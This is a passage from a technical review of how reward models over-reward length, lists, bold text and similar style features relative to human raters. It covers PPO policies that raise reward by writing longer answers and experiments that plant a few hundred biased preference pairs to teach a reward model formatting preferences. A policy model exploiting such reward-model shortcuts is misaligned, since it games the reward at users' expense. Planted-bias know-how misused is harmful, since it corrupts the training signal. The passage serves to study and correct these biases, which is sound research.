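Suppose two answers differ only in length, and raters pick the longer one 55.7% of the time. A perfect reward model scores the longer answer 0.23 points higher, which corresponds to a 55.7% chance that raters prefer it. But researchers usually record only which answer scores higher, and by that measure the longer answer wins every time. The model therefore looks far more biased toward length than its raters, even though it has learned their preference exactly.

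A reward model can also rely on length less than raters do. In the two-feature example, a fully trained model ranks the better answer first in every pair. The longer answer is better in about 53% of pairs, so the model picks the longer answer slightly less often than raters do.

A fair test would compare the model's predicted probability for each answer with the share of raters who chose it. Neither study does this, so we have to consider whether a model that had learned its raters' preferences exactly could have produced each result.

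### Length and reward in three datasets

Singhal and colleagues trained reward models from Llama-7B, an openly available language model, on three datasets. WebGPT's comparisons record human raters' choices between answers. The Stack dataset pairs answers from technical question sites and uses upvotes as labels. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers, one under a prompt asking for unhelpful output, and the prompt determined the label. Only WebGPT therefore provides direct evidence about raters.

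| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the labels | Raters | Upvotes | Prompts |
| Longer answer preferred in the data | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Longer answer scores higher (estimate) | 76% | 69% | 73% |

To compute the correlations, Singhal and colleagues took eight generated answers to each prompt, correlated length with reward within each set, and averaged the results. The last row converts these correlations into the same units as the first percentages. The conversion assumes that length and reward are jointly normal, so the longer of two answers scores higher with probability ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation.

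On WebGPT the estimate is 20 points above the raters' figure. A correlation of 0.72 also means that length accounts for about half the variation in reward among answers to the same question. A model that faithfully reproduced the raters' preferences could still produce some of this apparent excess. Eight answers from one language model may differ in little besides length, so even a small reward for length would largely determine their ranking. Longer answers may also contain more information, which the model would be right to reward.

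Other measurements are lower. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, found correlations of 0.18 to 0.39 for three reward models trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and attributed them to a shortcut the models had learned. *PIKA* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.31 over 5,000 prompts with five answers each. Its reward model picked the longest answer for 30.8% of prompts, compared with 20% by chance. Both papers calculate these correlations by pooling answers to different prompts. This usually weakens the correlation because scores for different prompts have no common baseline.

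Whether reward rises or falls with length depends on the training data. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model only on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, the correlation between reward and length was about −0.3, likely because refusals are short and often harmless. PPO against that model did not lengthen answers. Reward models therefore have no built-in preference for long text, which rules out the simplest version of the extractability view.

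### The reward gain that length does not explain

To estimate how much of a policy's average reward gain from training came from writing longer answers, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into buckets 20 tokens wide. Within each bucket they subtracted the starting model's average reward from the trained policy's, then averaged these differences across buckets, weighting each by its number of answers. The result, the non-length reward gain, estimates how much the reward would have risen if lengths had not changed.

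For example, suppose a model starts out writing 80 short answers with an average reward of 0 and 20 long ones with an average reward of 1. After training, it writes 20 short answers averaging 0.1 and 80 long ones averaging 1.1. The overall average has risen from 0.2 to 0.9, but the average within each length bucket has risen by only 0.1. The non-length gain is therefore 0.1 out of 0.7, or about 14%.

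On WebGPT, the non-length reward gain was 0.02 of a total gain of 0.82, or 2%, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. Stack answers were already close to the length limit before training, so the policy had little room to increase its reward by writing more.

Bucketing by length works poorly on WebGPT and Stack because the trained policy's answers overlapped very little in length with the starting model's, and a bucket with answers from only one model allows no comparison. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the KL penalty tripled, which kept the lengths closer together. The share rose to 15% on WebGPT, changed little on Stack at 57%, and fell to 19% on RLCD.

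These shares reflect what was easy to improve with PPO, which depends on the policy as well as the reward. A 7-billion-parameter model may be able to add sentences but not make its facts more accurate, even if the reward model would have rewarded accuracy. One would also expect a low share if raters valued extra detail and the starting model wrote too little.

### A reward that only counts tokens

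Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that knows nothing about content:

reward = 1 − |length/L − 1|,

where L is a target length, set at 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. A 100-token answer on WebGPT earns 0.64 and a 156-token answer earns the maximum of 1. They compared the resulting policies with the starting model, using a panel of 12 simulated raters built on OpenAI models. They also included a baseline that samples eight answers from the starting model and keeps the longest. Each entry gives the average length in tokens and the win rate against the starting model.

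| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the reward model | 230, 58% | 257, 58% | 94, 63% |
| PPO with the length formula | 118, 56% | 252, 59% | 98, 64% |
| The same without a KL penalty | 167, 53% | 248, 58% | 163, 51% |
| Longest of eight answers | 141, 48% | 249, 57% | 117, 52% |

Counting tokens did about as well as reward models trained on tens of thousands of comparisons. Either the models had learned little beyond length, or the simulated raters could not detect what else they had learned.

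The second possibility is real, because the simulated raters may favour long answers themselves, as Singhal and colleagues acknowledge. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) found that GPT-4 tended to prefer the longer of two answers that the same model had written to the same prompt. Without independent judgements of quality, though, we can't tell whether GPT-4 was biased towards length or correctly judged the longer answers to be better.

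Length bias in the judge can't explain all the results in the table. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time, whereas answers from the policy trained on the length formula averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Removing the KL penalty gave longer answers that won less often. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty blocks repetitive text, so the policy can lengthen its answers only by being more descriptive. If so, a crude reward for length can improve answers, and a reward model that favors length may also improve them somewhat for the same reason. That would support raters' preference for longer answers, but it is little evidence of whether the reward model favors length more than raters do.

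### Taking length out of the data

The most informative experiments changed the training pairs. In each dataset, Singhal and colleagues grouped pairs by length difference, in steps of 10 tokens, and discarded pairs until the longer answer won as often as it lost in every group. In a second variant, they added mismatched pairs, in which a prompt's own rejected answer is preferred to an answer to a different prompt. These pairs rewarded relevance and increased the data by a quarter. Each entry gives accuracy on held-out comparisons, then the correlation with length.

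| Training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Balanced for length | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| With mismatched pairs added | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |

Balancing removed the correlation on WebGPT, but it left the reward model barely better than chance and less accurate than simply choosing the longer answer. Either the model had learned almost nothing from these raters except length, or too few pairs remained to train it well. On Stack, the balanced model was 8 points less accurate but still useful. A policy trained on it wrote answers of 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the starting model, and the simulated raters preferred them to standard PPO's answers 57% of the time.

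In RLCD, the correlation surprisingly stayed at 0.62 although length no longer predicted the label. Singhal and colleagues take this as a sign that the bias is hard to remove, but models learn a shortcut only if it helps predict the label. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) tested this with image classifiers by inverting more of the images in one class than in the other, so that inversion hinted at the label. When inversion carried no information about the label, the classifiers did not use it. In RLCD, one answer in each pair came from a prompt designed to make it unhelpful, so the reward model may have learned to recognise helpful detail. New answers with more detail are longer, so their rewards would correlate with length even if the model ignored length itself.

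The mismatched pairs are the clearest sign that reward models rely on length more than raters do. On WebGPT, they roughly halved the correlation between reward and length and slightly raised accuracy, so the original model relied on length far more than predicting its raters' preferences required.

Changes on the policy side had less effect. Singhal and colleagues tried tripling the KL penalty, skipping updates on long answers, rescaling the rewards and subtracting a length penalty from the reward. These changes usually made answers shorter than standard PPO did, but the answers were still longer than the starting model's, and the reward was always lower than with standard PPO. In several runs that penalised or skipped long answers, the reward did not rise at all.

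### Confident predictions follow length

To see how the reliance on length develops, Singhal and colleagues trained reward models for five passes over the data. For each training pair, they subtracted the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's and averaged the difference over passes two to five. A large positive average means that the model scored the chosen answer well above the rejected one, and a large negative average means the reverse. They then grouped pairs by this average and measured how often the longer answer was the chosen one in each group.

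For most pairs, the gap between the chosen answer's reward and the rejected answer's was near zero, so the models had learned little about them. When the gap was large in either direction, the longer answer usually scored higher, whether raters had chosen or rejected it. The share of pairs in which the chosen answer was longer rose steadily as the gap went from negative to positive, most cleanly on WebGPT.

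Even a model that had learned its raters' preferences would make some confident mistakes, at a rate given by the Bradley-Terry formula. When two answers' scores differ by one point, the higher-scoring answer should win 73% of the time. In a plot of the WebGPT pairs, positive and negative score gaps look roughly symmetric, which suggests that the model's confident predictions were wrong nearly as often as they were right. If that holds at gaps of a point or more, the model was overconfident about length. It made these mistakes on pairs it had already trained on several times, so the labels that contradicted length had not corrected it.

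Singhal and colleagues conclude that a small set of easy, length-biased pairs dominates training because the model can't learn clear features from the rest. They tested this by training on about half the pairs, chosen for low confidence. On WebGPT, the correlation between reward and length fell only from 0.72 to 0.67, and accuracy fell to 58.8%, so removing the easy pairs did not help the model learn features beyond length.

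The 13-billion-parameter model was only slightly more accurate than the 7-billion-parameter one. Developers have changed their data since then, and Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found in *One Bias After Another* that several newer reward models penalise verbose answers even when they are correct. The 2023 numbers are out of date, but it is still unclear whether reward models rely on length more than raters do.

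### Answers rewritten to change one property

A correlation with length doesn't separate the effect of padding from that of content. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, therefore rewrote answers to exaggerate one property and showed people and models the same pairs of answers. They studied length, structure (mainly list formatting), jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness, meaning broad statements that mention many aspects of a topic without explaining any.

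For each question, GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add the property, then rewrote the result to remove the property. The study compared these two rewrites so that both would carry any traces of rewriting. For each property, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided. The judges were crowd workers for four properties and three of the paper's authors for vagueness, which used questions about language-processing research.

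The four reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, had all trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference data. Across the five properties, they disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The correlation between having more of a property and winning the comparison averaged −0.12 for the human judges and +0.36 for the models.

The models scored the longer rewrite higher in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. Ranking by score exaggerates a small preference but does not normally reverse one, so this gap is harder to dismiss than the correlations from 2023. The 26-point gap is also too large to be explained by sampling error. The human figure is based on the 89 length pairs that remained after removing ties and split votes, which gives it a margin of error of about 10 points either way.

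Disagreement is a less reliable measure than these averages, because the human judgements were noisy. Bharadwaj and colleagues score a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as ⅔, and the length pairs averaged 0.719. That implies only about one in six votes were unanimous, whereas three people choosing at random would agree a quarter of the time, though the option of calling a tie makes this comparison inexact. Individual readers had no strong preference on most of these pairs, so it matters little if a model disagrees with a near-random majority on many of them. With flattery, for example, people and models chose the flattering version at similar rates but still disagreed on 40.6% of pairs.

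The results for structure fit the rater-preference view well. The models chose the more structured version in 89.5% of pairs, people chose it about as often, and the two disagreed on only about 15% of pairs. People's rate was also so close to 100% that the models could not have exceeded it by much.

Vagueness and jargon produced the most disagreement, above 50% in both cases. The models scored the jargon version higher in 47.5% of pairs, against 20.9% for people, and the vague version higher in about 61%. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves, knowing what they were testing, though they agreed with one another more than the crowd workers did. In the published example, the vague answer has a series of labelled headings such as "Data Utilization", while the specific one is plain prose, so the reward model may have been rewarding headings.

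The length rewrites have a similar problem. They were supposed to make the answer longer and change nothing else, but the published example also adds facts. A short sentence on the benefits of exercise becomes a long one that mentions jogging, 30 minutes a day and a drop in cortisol. The new sentence is more specific, but it reads worse. People may have rejected the rewrites for their clumsy prose, and the models may have rewarded the extra facts.

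### Which raters?

Different people judged the rewrites and labelled the training data, so a gap between the judges and the models could reflect disagreement between the two groups of people. Bharadwaj and colleagues partly address this by examining 2,500 of the training pairs. Length correlated about as strongly with the training labels as with the new judges' choices, so at least in that sample, an unusual preference for length in the labels can't explain the models' preference for it. The training labels favoured jargon more than the judges did. When only one answer contained jargon, it was the preferred answer 54.4% of the time in the labels, so some of the models' preference for jargon came from the data.

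How much raters like length also depends on who they are. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) analysed 10,000 pairs of answers that experts, non-experts and GPT-4-Turbo had all judged. It measured how far each group's choices matched the more verbose answer beyond chance, on a scale from −1 to 1. The experts scored 0.30 and 0.32, the non-experts 0.37 and GPT-4-Turbo 0.38. If every pair gave a clear verdict, 0.30 would mean choosing the more verbose answer 65% of the time and 0.38 would mean 69%. A reward model that faithfully learned GPT-4-Turbo's choices would look biased towards length compared with the experts.

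Automated judges don't always favor length more than people do. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of answers in several languages, found that people were slightly more likely than language-model judges to pick the longer answer. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a blind comparison of chatbots, the longer answer won 72% of decisive human votes, close to the 76% estimated above for the WebGPT reward model. The two figures come from different models and questions, and some of the advantage in *RSI Arena* came from better chatbots writing more. Still, people's reliance on length isn't fixed, so a claim that a reward model exceeds it is meaningful only for particular raters judging particular answers.

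### What the excess means for the four views

The rater-preference view fits the evidence on lists better than the evidence on length, which it fits poorly. It is compatible with the 2023 results, since a faithful model might produce the same correlations, but on the rewritten pairs reward models favour longer answers that people reject. Anyone who attributes that result to clumsy rewrites would still need to explain why mismatched pairs halved the length correlation on WebGPT without reducing accuracy.

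These results are also evidence against amplification as the sole cause, because Bharadwaj and colleagues found the gap in reward models without training any policy. Amplification may still account for most of the increase in length that users see.

The extractability view predicted that reward models would rely on length more than raters do, and the image experiments by Hall and colleagues show that a classifier can exceed the bias in its labels for the reason this view gives. This happened mainly when inversion was easier to recognise than the class. The classifiers then relied on inversion heavily early in training, but when the class was easier to recognise, they relied on inversion less than the labels warranted. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018) adds that gradient descent gives too much weight to moderately predictive features when training data are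 scarce. That fits WebGPT, which is the smallest of the three datasets and has the strongest correlation.

The models overvalued vagueness by a wide margin, which is hard to reconcile with this view because a word count can't detect vagueness. The two would be consistent if the models were responding to headings or to the number of topics, but the study did not separate these.

These results are hardest to explain on the quality-concept view, because a model that scored answers on quality should have rejected the padded and vague ones, as people did. The best evidence for that view is that the models improved easily. Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had a given property, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and still labeled the original winner as preferred. They then fine-tuned the reward models on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per property. For length,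 training on 1,000 pairs reduced how often the models scored the longer rewrite higher from 60.1% to about 45%, still above the 33.7% rate at which people preferred it.

Average disagreement over the five properties fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on a general benchmark barely changed. Disagreement on length fell by only 3.4 points, with a confidence interval from an 18-point fall to an 11-point rise, and disagreement on structure and flattery rose slightly. The models may have learned a new surface rule, that padding is bad, without learning to judge quality, because in every added pair the padding went into the answer that had already lost.

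### Tests that could settle the question

Collecting more ordinary preference pairs won't show whether reward models rely on length more than raters do because, as *Reward Bias Substitution* notes, such pairs can leave a spurious feature indistinguishable from a relevant one. Even researchers who work on removing length bias, such as Zhao and colleagues, leave open whether human preference is independent of length.

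Testing for length bias requires pairs of answers that separate length from content. *Judging the Judges* (2026) uses two sets of such pairs to test language models that act as judges. In 50 expansion pairs, the longer answer elaborates without adding facts. In 25 truncation pairs, the shorter answer is a full one cut to about 40% of its length. A judge that follows length picks the longer answer in both sets, while one that follows quality picks it only in the truncation pairs. Three judges favoured the padded answers in the expansion pairs and picked the complete answers in 88% to 100% of the truncation pairs, so they responded to content but still rewarded padding.

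The same design would work for a reward model if the raters who labelled its training data also judged the pairs. With enough raters on each pair, one could compare the share who chose the longer answer with the model's predicted probability of that choice, which would avoid the distortion that ranking introduces. The comparison would need more votes than anyone has collected on rewritten pairs. Distinguishing a preference of 55.7% from one of 60% takes about 1,000 independent votes, and the length test by Bharadwaj and colleagues used 300.

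Developers could also investigate the cause of a reward model's excess reliance on length by repeating the comparison with raters on checkpoints from one training run. The extractability view predicts that the excess shrinks as training continues.

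## How much data does it take to teach a preference for lists and bold text?

If training picks up whichever feature is easiest to extract, a small number of pairs should be enough to make a reward model prefer lists or bold text. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024; published at ACL 2025) deliberately trained such preferences into reward models. Adding about 500 pairs to a base set of 71,600 raised the rate at which a reward model picked the bold version of an answer from 57.5% to 88%. Those pairs favored formatting much more clearly than ordinary preference data does, so the result is weaker evidence that formatting preferences are easy to learn.

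### Removing one pattern at a time

Zhang and colleagues first measured the preferences of existing models. They had seven open chat models answer prompts from Chatbot Arena, selected answers that contained a given pattern, and removed only that pattern. This gave 200 pairs of original and edited answers for each pattern. A judge indifferent to bold text would pick the bold version half the time. The table counts a tie as half a win.

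| Judge | Bold | Lists | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, prompted as a judge | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% |
| Skywork-Critic, which writes out a verdict | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% |
| Pairwise-model, which compares two answers directly | 97% | 93.5% | 70.5% |
| FsfairX, an ordinary reward model | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% |
| OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX retrained to remove other biases | 77.5% | 84% | 28% |
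| ArmoRM, which scores several qualities separately | 98% | 50.5% | 55% |
| Zephyr, a DPO policy judged by its implicit reward | 37.5% | 50% | 26.5% |

Two entries for lists are doubtful. The paper's appendix gives counts that imply 71% for GPT-4 Turbo and 82% for Zephyr.

Six of the seven judges favoured bold text, but the rate at which they preferred emoji ranged from 15% to 97%, so reward models do not share a general preference for decoration. The retraining that produced OffsetBias strengthened the preference for lists, although it did not target formatting.

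As with length, these rates show the direction of a preference but not its size. GPT-4 Turbo declared a tie on 53% of the list pairs and 19% of the bold pairs. It is also not clear that the ideal rate is 50%, since removing the markers from a list can make it harder to read.

Formatting can outweigh content. In one example, GPT-4 ranked a plain solution to a trigonometry problem below a more rigorous one, but reversed the ranking after Zhang and colleagues added bold text to the plain solution. They chose the example to illustrate the effect, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

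### Planting the preference

For the injection experiment, Zhang and colleagues took answer pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset scored by GPT-4, and kept those whose scores differed by more than one point. They deleted every sample that contained the pattern under study. Then they added pairs in which the formatted answer was labeled as better than the same answer without the formatting, and trained a reward model from Llama-3-8B-it, an open chat model, for one pass over the data.

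| Planted pairs (share of the base data) | Bold version picked | List version picked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| About 100 (0.14%) | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| About 250 (0.35%) | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| About 500 (0.70%) | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| About 1,000 (1.40%) | – | 79.5% |
| Both: 500 bold and 1,000 list | 83.0% | 80.0% |

The first 100 list pairs added 20 points, and the next 900 added only 8. The preference for bold text changed little at first, then rose 22 points between 250 and 500 pairs. When Zhang and colleagues planted the two patterns in equal numbers, the bias towards bold text dominated, so they doubled the share of list pairs in the mixture. They do not explain why bold text dominated. A model usually fails to learn one feature because another already accounts for the pairs that would have taught it, but here separate pairs taught each pattern. The results with few pairs would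 also suggest that lists should dominate, since 100 pairs taught a preference for lists faster than one for bold text.

Zhang and colleagues conclude from the first row that a bias towards bold text survives the removal of every bold answer from the data, but the evidence is thin. The 57.5% figure comes from 200 pairs, so its margin of error is about 7 points and the excess over 50% is barely significant. Elsewhere in the paper, a reward model trained after a similar clean-up picked the bold version 49% of the time and the list version 52.5%. If the bias is real, it may come from the starting model, Llama-3-8B-it, a chat model that already writes a good deal of bold text.

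### From the reward model to the policy

Zhang and colleagues then trained policies against the reward model with both planted preferences. They began with a version of Llama-3-8B that had learned to follow instructions but had received no preference training. In ordinary DPO, the reward model ranked five answers to each prompt, and training used the best and the worst as a pair. In iterative DPO, they split the prompts into three batches and had the latest policy write fresh answers for each. They measured how many of the final answers contained each pattern:

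| Policy | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.4% | 27.0% |
| DPO, one round | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| DPO, three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |

One round of DPO multiplied the odds of bold text by about twelve and the odds of a list by about two. Three rounds on the same number of prompts increased formatting much more, because each round ranked answers from a policy that already used more of it. The policies also improved on general tests, and on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares answers, the length-corrected win rate rose from 10% to 33% after three rounds.

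An effect this large can occur without the planted pairs. The paper compares its results with two policies that other teams trained from the same starting model on larger, ordinary preference datasets. One used bold text in 41.5% of its answers and the other used lists in 57.4%. In a separate test starting from Llama-3-8B-it, DPO increased the use of bold text and lists even with the reward model trained on cleaned data. This fits the amplification view, although a reward model with no preference for formatting would produce the same increase if the formatted answers happened to be better.

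Best-of-N sampling had a smaller effect. With the doubly biased reward model, the share of chosen answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9% as N grew, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%.

### Labels built from separate scores

UltraFeedback had less formatting bias than the other datasets that Zhang and colleagues examined. GPT-4 scored each UltraFeedback answer for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and the answer with the higher average won. In AlpacaEval, GPT-4 gave a single overall verdict. Winning answers were 13% longer than losing ones in UltraFeedback and 36% longer in AlpacaEval.

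Averaging the four scores could reduce the bias in two ways. A judge scoring truthfulness has to look at an answer's claims, which bold text doesn't affect. And if formatting still adds half a point to the helpfulness score, it adds only an eighth of a point to the average. The one-point threshold that Zhang and colleagues used filters out more of the effect, because formatting alone would have to add a total of four points across the four scores to create a pair.

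The two datasets are only loosely comparable because their answers come from different models. Scoring several qualities separately before combining them, as ArmoRM does, doesn't remove every bias. ArmoRM was close to neutral on lists and emoji but picked the bold version 98% of the time.

### Why the planted pairs teach so quickly

The planted pairs were a small share of the cleaned data, but they were the only pairs that compared a formatted answer with an unformatted one, and the formatted answer won every time. Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of another win after n straight wins at (n + 1)/(n + 2), so after 100 planted pairs an ideal learner would be 99% confident that the next bold version will win. The reward model picked the bold version 61% of the time, so it learned less than the evidence justified.

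Ordinary data favors structure far less consistently. In the Skywork pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, raters chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one of the two had structure. The answers in all of those pairs also differed in content.

The two-feature model shows that a reward model can pass the test with only a weak preference for bold text. Suppose that bold text has the same amplitude as length, 4, and that in 0.7% of pairs only one answer uses it, and that answer is always preferred. The first training step then makes bold text worth ½ × 4² × 0.007 × η, or 0.056η points, against 0.25η for quality. This reward model would still prefer a better plain answer to a worse bold one, but it would always pick the bold version of two otherwise identical answers.

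A noisier injection had a much weaker effect. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, inserted the sentence "Yes, you are right." into human-labelled pairs from HelpSteer3. In the most heavily altered version, 80% of the data carried the sentence, and 70% of the time it was in the chosen answer. An ordinary reward model trained on this data matched the raters on 86.4% of natural test pairs. When Li and colleagues added the sentence to the rejected answers, accuracy fell to 79.7%. A cue in most of the data therefore cost under 7 points, because the labels often contradicted it and because the test answers still differed in content. (Their separate experiment on bold text and lists uses the recipe of Zhang and colleagues and has the same baseline win rates, 89.0% and 92.5%, so it is not an independent replication.)

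### The missing control

Zhang and colleagues did not run a matching test for quality, so their experiment can't show that a preference for formatting is easier to teach than one for quality. As a control, researchers could copy each of the same UltraFeedback answers and introduce one error, such as a claim that exercise raises the risk of diabetes, without changing the length or formatting. They would label the correct version as preferred, add 100, 250, 500 or 1,000 of these pairs to the same base data, and test the reward model on new pairs with different errors.

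The base data already teaches some truthfulness, so the model would start well above 50% accuracy and have less room to improve. Comparing the average score gap between the two versions at each dose would avoid this limit and show how strong each preference is. The pretrained network must be able to recognise the errors, or the test would measure its knowledge instead of how fast it learns a preference.

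If 100 pairs teach a preference for lists and 1,000 pairs about errors barely change the score gap between correct and incorrect responses, formatting takes less data to learn than correctness, as the extractability view implies. If both are learned at a similar rate, the original experiment shows only that reward models learn quickly from clean pairs, and the bias in ordinary reward models must come from what ordinary preference data contains. The quality-concept view also predicts that pairs about one kind of error should improve judgements about others.

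Suitable pairs already exist for some subjects. *RightDiff* (2026) trains partly on code pairs made by putting bugs into working programs and removing giveaways such as error comments.

Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned models on 500 to 1,000 rewritten pairs per property, which cut the models' disagreement with human judges by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon. A few hundred targeted pairs can apparently teach more than formatting, unless the models learned only a surface rule.

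By contrast, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, trained reward models on up to 15 million pairs of forum answers ranked by votes. The models kept getting better at spotting answers with planted factual errors as the data grew, and larger models improved steadily on more of the tests that used questions with checkable answers. Accuracy therefore seems to take a lot of data to learn. But forum answers differ in many ways at once and votes are noisy, so the contrast with the 500 planted pairs reflects the kind of data as much as the feature being learned. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) suggests that LoRA, a method that trains only small additions to a network, suits stylistic preferences better than a preference for accuracy. This is one possible reason it gives for weak results, along with small samples and untuned settings.

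### Formatting in newer reward models

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, had three reward models score five answers to each of 60,000 prompts, then compared the highest-scored answer to each prompt with the lowest-scored. The table shows how often the highest-scored answer had more of each feature, among pairs that differed on it.

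| Reward model | Length | Paragraph breaks | Exclamation marks | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM (2 billion parameters) | 54.9% | 55.9% | 67.6% | 65.3% |
| FsfairX (8 billion) | 63.2% | 57.4% | 52.0% | 67.1% |
| INF (70 billion) | 50.8% | 55.4% | 65.0% | 66.8% |

INF hardly favours longer answers, yet it picks the answer with more bold text two thirds of the time. A preference for length can't explain that, but better answers may contain more bold text. Results for FsfairX show that such associations can mislead. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, FsfairX was right 90.8% of the time when the better answer had more exclamation marks and 71.1% when it had fewer. But when the audit by Zhang and colleagues removed only the exclamation marks, it picked the version that had them just 28.5% of the time. The gap on RewardBench must come from something else that goes with exclamation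 marks.

Benchmarks can also contain formatting cues. *UNMASK* (2026), an automatic search for shortcuts in labelled data, found that markdown headers help separate right answers from wrong ones in the factuality part of RewardBench 2, so a reward model could gain or lose points there without judging any facts.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, assembled Arena votes in which the voter's choice conflicted with style. Five reward models agreed with the voters on 32.8% of these pairs on average. Because the set contains only votes that went against style, a model that had learned voters' average taste exactly would also do badly on it.

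Human judgements of the same pairs are a better check, but two studies that collected them disagree. *Judging the Judges* compared plain and markdown versions of identical content and found that four of five language-model judges picked markdown in 73–97% of 30 pairs, while two people picked it 57% of the time on average. In the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people favoured lists about as much as the reward models did. Because one study had only two annotators and the other used rewritten answers, it remains unclear how much raters share reward models' preference for formatting.

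Shinoda and colleagues and *SteerRM* (2026) both trace formatting signals mainly to the early layers of reward models, as expected for features that are easy to extract. Shinoda and colleagues also trained Gemma 2 9B with DPO on the three reward models' rankings. The number of bold markers per answer rose from 14.8 to between 18.6 and 21.2, depending on the reward model. With FsfairX and INF, most of the increase came from longer answers, and bold text became only 3% and 6% denser, respectively. With GRM, bold text became 23% denser.

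## Is length simpler inside the network than quality, and does that change with model size?

Length is usually easy to find and remove in a trained reward model. Fein and colleagues changed how four of five reward models treated long answers by deleting a single direction from the network's last hidden state. The extractability view requires the stronger claim that length was easier than quality to learn during training, which no one seems to have measured. The evidence on model size is mixed. Larger policies seem to rely less on length than very small ones, but the influence of style hardly changes among reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters.

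### Deleting one direction

Three of the four recent models come from Skywork's second series and start from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 0.6B. The other is from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI) and also starts from Llama 3.1 8B. The fifth model is a 2023 reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant, built on DeBERTa, a successor to BERT with about 0.4 billion parameters.

To find a direction for length, Fein and colleagues took correct solutions to school maths problems in a short and a padded form. They ran each through the reward model and recorded h, the hidden state at the last token, just before the reward head. They averaged h over the padded solutions, subtracted the average over the short ones and rescaled the result to a vector p of size 1. This is a difference-of-means probe. The number p·h measures how far an answer lies along the direction. They then replaced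 each hidden state with

h − (p·h)p,

which sets that number to zero for every answer and leaves the rest of the state alone. The method is called null-space projection, and it requires no retraining.

If the reward head is linear with weights w, the score is w·h, and the projection changes it by −(p·h)(w·p). Here p·h measures how strongly the hidden state h represents the answer as padded, and w·p measures how much the head rewards that. Padded answers lose points if w·p is positive and gain points if it is negative. If w·p is zero, the scores don't change, even when the hidden state records length perfectly. Replacing w with w − (w·p)p and leaving the hidden states alone would give the same scores, so the method amounts to a small edit of the final layer.

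### Right answers, short and padded

The maths problems came from GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct tried each one 100 times, and Fein and colleagues kept one correct and one incorrect solution per problem, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. The same model then lengthened the correct solution to an average of 477 words, with instructions to keep the answer. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the short incorrect one, before and after the projection. Guessing would give 50%.

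| Reward model | Correct solution is short | Correct solution is padded |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (DeBERTa) | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork (Qwen3 0.6B) | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork (Qwen3 8B) | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| Skywork (Llama 3.1 8B) | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |
| AllenAI (Llama 3.1 8B) | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |

The DeBERTa model could not distinguish correct from incorrect solutions of similar length. It reached 83.7% accuracy on the padded solutions because it preferred long text, and its accuracy fell back to chance once the projection removed that preference. The newer models' accuracy on short solutions changed by no more than a point after the projection, so whatever they use to recognise a correct solution lies mostly outside the length direction.

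The small 2023 model did badly on more than school arithmetic, which is a hard test for a model of its size and age. On RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, it gave the better answers an average score of 0.514 and the worse ones 0.509. It was right 26.4% of the time, against 69.8% to 89.4% for the others. Size alone can't explain the difference, because the smallest Skywork model is only slightly larger. The two also differ in pretraining and preference data, and the study can't show which of these helped the newer models.

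A similar contrast appears within one model. On RM-Bench requests that ought to be refused, the Gemma 2 9B reward model of Wang, Donoway and Murfet was right 98.6% of the time when both answers had the same style and 96.9% when the wrong answer had the richer style. The same change in style lowered its accuracy from 60.6% to 21.4% on maths, and from 52.2%, close to guessing, to 29.1% on code. Style therefore mattered least where the model had another strong signal to use. That signal may have been shallow, since refusals contain stock phrases that are easy to detect.

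### Models that penalise padding

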